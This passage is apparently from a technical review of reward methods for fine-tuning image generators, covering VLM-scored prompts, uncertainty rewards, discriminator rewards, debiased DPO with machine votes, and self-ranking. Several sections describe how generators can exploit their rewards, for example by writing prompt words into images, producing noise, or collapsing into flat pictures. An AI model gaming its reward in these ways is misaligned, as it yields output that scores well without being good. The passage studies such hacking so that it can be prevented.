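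Using one VLM for both captions and reward can also hide the VLM's own errors. If Qwen3-VL tends to describe four small clocks as three, some captions of photographs with four clocks will say three, and a generated image with four may then earn the full reward. Details that the VLM seldom mentions will also be rare in the prompts. Gemini's verdicts and GenEval's detector offer some protection against mistaking such errors for progress, since neither comes from the Qwen family.

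The developer can partly control what the prompt covers. For a generator of shopping posters, Liu and colleagues asked the model to transcribe the text in the image instead of describing the image, and replaced the caption with a list of the required words. The share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%. Qwen3.5-Plus checked the 5,000 test cases, so this result depends on a judge related to the reward model.

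### When the VLM misreads the image

Even when the prompt names a detail, the reward can only reflect what the VLM perceives. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, some about images and some about text alone. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second judge attributed 72% of the wrong answers to perception.

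The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all questions correctly on a single try, even though the team had chosen questions that earlier models got wrong, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that the models misread 73% of images. None of the 18 models is from the Qwen family. The errors that remain in otherwise strong models concern much the same properties that a reward for fine detail has to judge.

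Having the VLM reason step by step wouldn't help much. Liu and colleagues list the lack of such reasoning as a limitation of PromptEcho, since the VLM only scores a given text. But when Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time fell by 42.4 percentage points for mathematics and symbol manipulation and by only 3.1 for vision. A single pass may therefore be almost as accurate for counting fingers.

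*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger relative of PromptEcho's VLM. Given three tries, it correctly answered only 8.4% of the counting questions and 30.1% of the colour questions. The best of the eight models tested reached 27.5% on counting. These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary images, because the benchmark excludes questions that models could already answer. One of the remaining questions asks how many rings in a picture match the colour of a marked one, and the answer is 106.

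Scoring images is also easier for the VLM than answering questions about them. It can give a useful reward even if it would answer with the wrong number, as long as it gives "five" a higher probability for the image with five fingers than for the one with six. If it makes the same mistake on every image in the group, the mistake cancels out. Errors that vary from image to image are more harmful, because training can favour the images that the VLM misreads.

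In one HumanSightBench image, a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. This kind of error is a particular problem for PromptEcho because it could lead to rewarding a generator that misspells a requested word. The prompt contains the correct spelling, so a VLM that favors familiar words may give it a high probability even when the letters in the picture are wrong. A generator could also exploit the VLM's reading ability by writing words from the prompt into the picture, which might make the rest of the prompt easier to predict.

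### The generator's own uncertainty as the reward

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, dispense with the outside VLM too. They train Janus-Pro, which here writes a short description of the planned image before generating it token by token. At every step the generator assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the reward is higher when these probabilities are more even:

reward at one step = −KL(U ‖ π),

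where π is the generator's distribution over the next token and U gives every token the same probability. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a reward of −2.08, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give −0.12. The trainer adds up the rewards over all text and image tokens and uses GRPO to favour the outputs with the highest totals.

IRIS rewards uncertainty, whereas similar work on mathematics rewards confidence. Chen and colleagues had noticed that Janus-Pro became less certain about image tokens when they trained it on ordinary image rewards, and that its most confident pictures were plain and uniform. On WISE, IRIS raised Janus-Pro-1B's realism from 0.355 to 0.492 and its consistency with the prompt from 0.242 to 0.318. The larger Janus-Pro-7B's overall score rose only from 0.469 to 0.471, and its consistency fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Training the larger model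 on ORM gave an overall score of 0.485, so the claim that IRIS outperforms individual outside rewards doesn't hold for that model on WISE.

IRIS can't detect a local flaw. It measures uncertainty at each image token, but combines the measurements into one total and gives every token the same advantage. Even a separate reward for each token wouldn't help, because uncertainty is not a sign of error. If the generator's uncertainty is high when it draws a hand, the tokens around the hand may raise the reward whether or not the fingers come out right.

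The reward can also be exploited, because random output maximises its formula. When Chen and colleagues increased uncertainty directly by gradient descent, the generator produced meaningless images after a few hundred steps. GRPO avoided this over 800 steps, probably because it only selects among images that the generator already makes. But even with GRPO, results deteriorated quickly after 200 steps when the reward covered only the image tokens.

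### A discriminator trained on reference images

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model during training. Its method, Adv-GRPO, trains the reward model as a discriminator that distinguishes good reference images from the generator's current output. The generator gets a higher reward when the discriminator rates its images as more like the references. This keeps the reward model current as the generator's output changes, without new votes.

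The team first applied the idea to PickScore, updating part of it whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than the references. Stable Diffusion 3 trained this way reached almost the same PickScore as with ordinary Flow-GRPO (22.78 against 22.82), but human experts preferred its image quality 70.0% of the time.

The second version is more relevant to small details. It uses DINO, a vision model that learned from images without labels. DINO stays frozen and produces one list of features for the whole image and one for each small patch. A small classifier h scores these lists, and the reward is

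R = 0.7 × h(whole image) + 0.3 × average of h(patch) over randomly chosen patches.

This reward can register a flaw without a prompt that mentions it. If patches with smeared skin or broken texture are common in the generated images and rare in the references, h can learn to score them lower. But a hand that covers 5% of the picture supplies about 5% of the patches and so only about 1.5% of the total weight, apart from its effect on the whole-image score. The generator still gets one advantage for the entire picture. An extra finger may also be harder to detect than bad texture, since each finger can look normal by itself.

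Human experts preferred the trained generator's images to the untrained generator's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and also preferred them for quality, which included coherent structure and freedom from artifacts. This is more direct evidence about visible flaws than Liu and colleagues provide for PromptEcho, though the experts judged quality as a whole and didn't count malformed hands. The GenEval score also rose from 0.61 to 0.69, even though the reward doesn't explicitly check images against the prompt.

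A generator can exploit this reward by copying whatever most easily distinguishes the references from its own images. Mao and colleagues demonstrate this deliberately by using anime and science-fiction pictures as references to shift the generator to those styles. The generator would copy an unintended difference in colour or lighting in the same way. Constant updating is only a partial defence. The team treats it as a sign of possible hacking when generated images score higher on average than references, yet the paper's appendix reports that they scored higher throughout training.

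The references also limit what the discriminator can learn about hands. In the main experiments they came from another generator, Qwen-Image. If its hands are wrong about as often as those of the generator in training, six fingers don't help the discriminator tell the two sets apart, so it isn't trained to penalise them. Photographs would supply correct hands, but they differ from generated images in many other ways, and the discriminator might learn those differences first.

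## Correcting machine-made votes with a small human sample

A VLM can vote on image pairs very cheaply, but its errors tend to follow a pattern. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, often votes for a coherent style where people care more about photographic realism. Treating its votes as human ones trains the generator toward the same bias. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents DeDPO, a method that keeps the machine votes but uses a small sample of human votes to measure the bias in the machine votes and subtract it.

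Collecting more votes from the same VLM wouldn't reveal the bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language models that compare texts. Suppose a judge scores each text as θ + cx, where θ is the text's quality, x is a visible feature such as elaborate wording, and c is the judge's bias toward that feature. Adding δx to every text's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every score unchanged, so one can't tell from the votes whether the judge overrates elaborate texts or is fair and those texts really are better. Telling these cases apart requires trusted labels, or matched pairs that present the same content with and without the feature.

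### The corrected loss

DeDPO calculates its loss in three steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss on all N pairs using the machine votes, and take the average.
2. On the n pairs that people labelled, compute the loss once with the human vote and once with the machine vote, and average the difference.
3. Add the two averages.

In symbols, with ℓ for the loss on one pair,

loss = average over N pairs of ℓ(machine) + average over n pairs of [ℓ(human) − ℓ(machine)].

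If people label a random sample of pairs, the machine-vote loss has the same expected value on the sample as on all pairs. The two machine terms then cancel on average, leaving the loss that human votes on every pair would give. This holds no matter how poor the machine votes are, provided the VLM didn't learn from the human votes in the sample.

The formula comes from Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*. They point out that pooling human and machine labels gives almost the same formula, except that pooling divides the summed differences by N instead of n. If people label 5% of the pairs, pooling therefore applies only 5% of the correction.

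### An illustration with 500 human votes

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has 10,000 pairs of images, and one image in each pair has a clearly worse hand. A VLM prefers that image in 30% of pairs. People asked which image is better overall would prefer it in only 20%, where the rest of the picture makes up for the hand. The developer doesn't know the 20% figure, so they have people vote on 500 random pairs.

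In those 500 pairs, the VLM chose the image with the worse hand 155 times (31.0%) and people chose it 104 times (20.8%). Subtracting this 10.2-point difference from the VLM's overall rate of 30.0% gives a corrected estimate of 19.8%, which is slightly closer to the truth than the 20.8% from the human votes alone. The VLM's rate was 1 point higher in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample had slightly too many pairs in which the worse hand wins, and the correction adjusts for that.

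How much the machine votes help depends on how well they agree with people pair by pair. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% error of such an estimate as

±1.96 × √( Var(machine − human)/n + Var(machine)/N ).

(The formula assumes that the two averages come from separate pairs. The overlap here changes the result by only about 0.1 points.)

The table compares two VLMs that both choose the worse hand in 30% of pairs. The consistent VLM chooses it whenever people do, and in another 10% of all pairs. The erratic VLM chooses it in only half of the pairs where people do, and disagrees with people in 30% of all pairs.

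| Estimate | Average result | Error with the consistent VLM | Error with the erratic VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 human votes only | 20% | ±3.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| 10,000 machine votes only | 30% | ±0.9 | ±0.9 |
| Human and machine votes pooled | 29.5% | ±0.9 | ±0.9 |
| Corrected | 20% | ±2.8 | ±4.8 |
| Corrected, machine votes at half weight | 20% | ±2.4 | ±3.7 |

The correction removes the bias in both cases, but the developer would do better to ignore the erratic VLM's votes. A common remedy is to use the human sample to estimate how much weight to give the machine votes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this can also make the estimate worse, because estimating the weight adds error. For data that follow a bell curve, it helps only if the correlation between machine and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold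 is 0.04 with 500 labels and 0.24 with 20. The erratic VLM's votes have a correlation of about 0.22 with human labels, so they would probably be useful with 500 human labels but not with 20.

Pham and colleagues don't estimate a weight, but their training has a fixed one. Each batch contains equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled pairs, and the loss then simplifies to

ℓ(human) + ½ [ ℓ(machine, unlabelled pairs) − ℓ(machine, labelled pairs) ].

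This is the half-weight version in the last row of the table.

The correction also gives a lot of weight to pairs where the human and the VLM disagree. If a vote for the second image counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0, the training target for a labelled pair is twice the human vote, minus the machine vote. When they disagree, the target is 2 or −1, which no probability can reach. In ordinary DPO, a pair's effect on training fades as the generator learns it. With a target of 2, the effect stays at least as strong as that of a completely wrong prediction in ordinary DPO, so the generator could overfit to a few disputed pairs.

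### DeDPO against human votes and uncorrected mixtures

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. They kept the human votes on a quarter of the pairs (1,250) and replaced the rest with votes from Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed with people about 83% of the time. Their uncorrected mixture gives the human and machine averages equal weight, so it is less biased than simple pooling. In the illustration, it would give 25%, where pooling gives 29.5%.

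| Votes used in training | SD 1.5: PickScore | SD 1.5: HPSv3 | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 22.57 | 6.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 5.07 | 22.61 | 6.71 |
| The same votes with DeDPO | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.83 | 6.99 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 22.84 | 7.01 |

DeDPO beat training on the human votes alone and training on the uncorrected mixture, and did about as well as training on 5,000 human votes. On pairs from HPDv2, where Qwen agreed with people about 93% of the time, DeDPO's lead over the mixture was mostly within the noise.

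The results don't show that 3,750 machine votes can replace 3,750 human ones. Early in training, a vote pushes the generator in one of two opposite directions, so with 83% agreement, the correlation between human and machine pushes is roughly 2 × 0.83 − 1, or 0.66. Giving the machine votes half weight then reduces the variance of the average push to about 67% of what the 1,250 human votes give alone, equivalent to having about 1,860 human votes. This rough estimate assumes that agreement is similar across all kinds of pairs. The scores may closely match those from 5,000 votes because extra votes have little effect on them. On HPDv2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the same PickScore from 5,000 human votes as from 1,250.

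The same calculation predicts that machine votes with 50% agreement would do harm, and one of the team's tests supports this. When they flipped votes at random until agreement fell to 50%, DeDPO's PickScore was 21.65, better than the uncorrected mixture (21.56) but worse than the human votes alone (21.76). Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can add variance, and they don't guarantee that it is harmless. Errors that followed a pattern did less damage. With votes from CLIP, which also agreed with people only 50% of the time, DeDPO scored close to its result with Qwen.

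About 20 people also compared the generators' images without knowing which generator had made each one. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO's images to those from the uncorrected mixture 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% overall. They preferred images from the generator trained on 5,000 human votes to DeDPO's 54.0% of the time overall. They did not compare DeDPO with a generator trained on the 1,250 human votes alone, so only the automatic scores suggest that adding corrected machine votes was worthwhile.

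The team had used PickScore to choose the 5,000 pairs and leave out ambiguous ones, which probably also removed many pairs that differ mainly in a small detail. On randomly chosen pairs, DeDPO's PickScore lead over the mixture was 0.06 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.01 for another generator, PixArt-Σ. Its lead on ImageReward was clearer.

### A generator that ranks its own images

DeDPO's correction works poorly when the judge has learned from the same human votes. A judge fitted to the labelled pairs makes few errors on them, so the measured difference between its votes and the human votes is close to zero even if the judge is often wrong elsewhere. When Pham and colleagues used the generator they were training as the judge, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84.

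He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, rely on that kind of judge without any correction. They first train a generator by DPO on 50,000 human votes, about 6% of the 851,293 usable votes in Pick-a-Pic v2. This is a smaller share than DeDPO's 25% but forty times as many votes. The generator then makes eight images for each new prompt and scores them with

score(x) = (β/2) × [L₀(x) − L(x)],

where L and L₀ are again the noise-prediction errors of the current and the original generator. If the original error is 0.200 for two images and the current errors are 0.195 and 0.198, the image with 0.195 wins because training has improved the generator more on it. This is the reward implied by DPO, so it applies what the generator learned from the human votes to new images.

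The highest- and lowest-scoring images form a new pair. He and colleagues mix these pairs with the original human ones, train with DPO again, and repeat the process with new prompts. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.62 | −0.013 | 26.21 |
| 50,000 human votes | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
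| SAIL, round 2 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2 without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 26.75 |
| DPO on all the human votes | 21.07 | 0.206 | 26.57 |

SAIL beat DPO trained on the full dataset on two of these three scores, but not on PickScore, which is trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. Some of SAIL's lead may come from the extra training on fresh images. When the team started from the generator trained on all the votes, two rounds of self-ranking raised ImageReward from 0.206 to 0.430. The team reports only automatic scores, not human judgments of the trained generators.

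The human pairs in the mix seem to limit how much errors accumulate. Without them, PickScore fell below its round 1 level, although the other two scores still rose. He and colleagues also saw images from different random seeds become more alike, and the generator's rankings become overconfident and less accurate. Even with the human pairs, a fourth round on another set of prompts slightly lowered PickScore and ImageReward, while HPSv2 rose.

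Subtracting the original generator's error probably helps too. *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that earned a higher reward the better it predicted noise added to its own images. In some runs it collapsed into producing flat, textureless pictures, on which noise is easy to predict. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent this, so the team made other changes, including restricting training to the last 60% of the denoising steps. In SAIL, a flat picture gains little if the original generator's error on it is also low.

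Neither safeguard detects a wrong ranking. Every round reuses the same human pairs, and nobody votes on the new images. If the first 50,000 votes teach the generator to favour polish over correct hands, it will rank its own images the same way and train on those rankings. Having people vote on a random sample of each round's new pairs would allow a correction like DeDPO's, since the generator wouldn't have trained on those votes yet.

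### A correction for hands needs a question about hands

Both teams worked with overall preferences, and neither measured hands, lettering or any other local attribute, so using either method for such an attribute is an extrapolation. In the illustration, even a perfect correction would leave the image with the worse hand winning 20% of pairs, because people vote that way when asked which image is better overall.

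Asking people which hand is better, instead of which image is better overall, changes what the sample measures. Annotators take about as long to judge distortion as to give an overall vote. If people chose the worse hand in only 2% of pairs, the 500 human answers alone would give that rate to within ±1.2 points. Using them to correct the VLM's old votes on overall quality would give an error of at least ±4.0 points, so the VLM should also be asked about the hand, if it can distinguish the fingers well enough to answer.

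A random sample contains few examples of rare differences. If only one pair in 20 differs in the hands, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 such pairs. With overall votes, the estimated rate for those pairs has an error of about ±16 points using the human votes alone, and still about ±12 with the consistent VLM. A developer could sample pairs with visible hands for human labeling at ten times the rate of other pairs, and keep the correction unbiased by giving each of those labels a tenth of the weight. Pham and colleagues' theory allows for such unequal sampling, but their experiments use only random samples.
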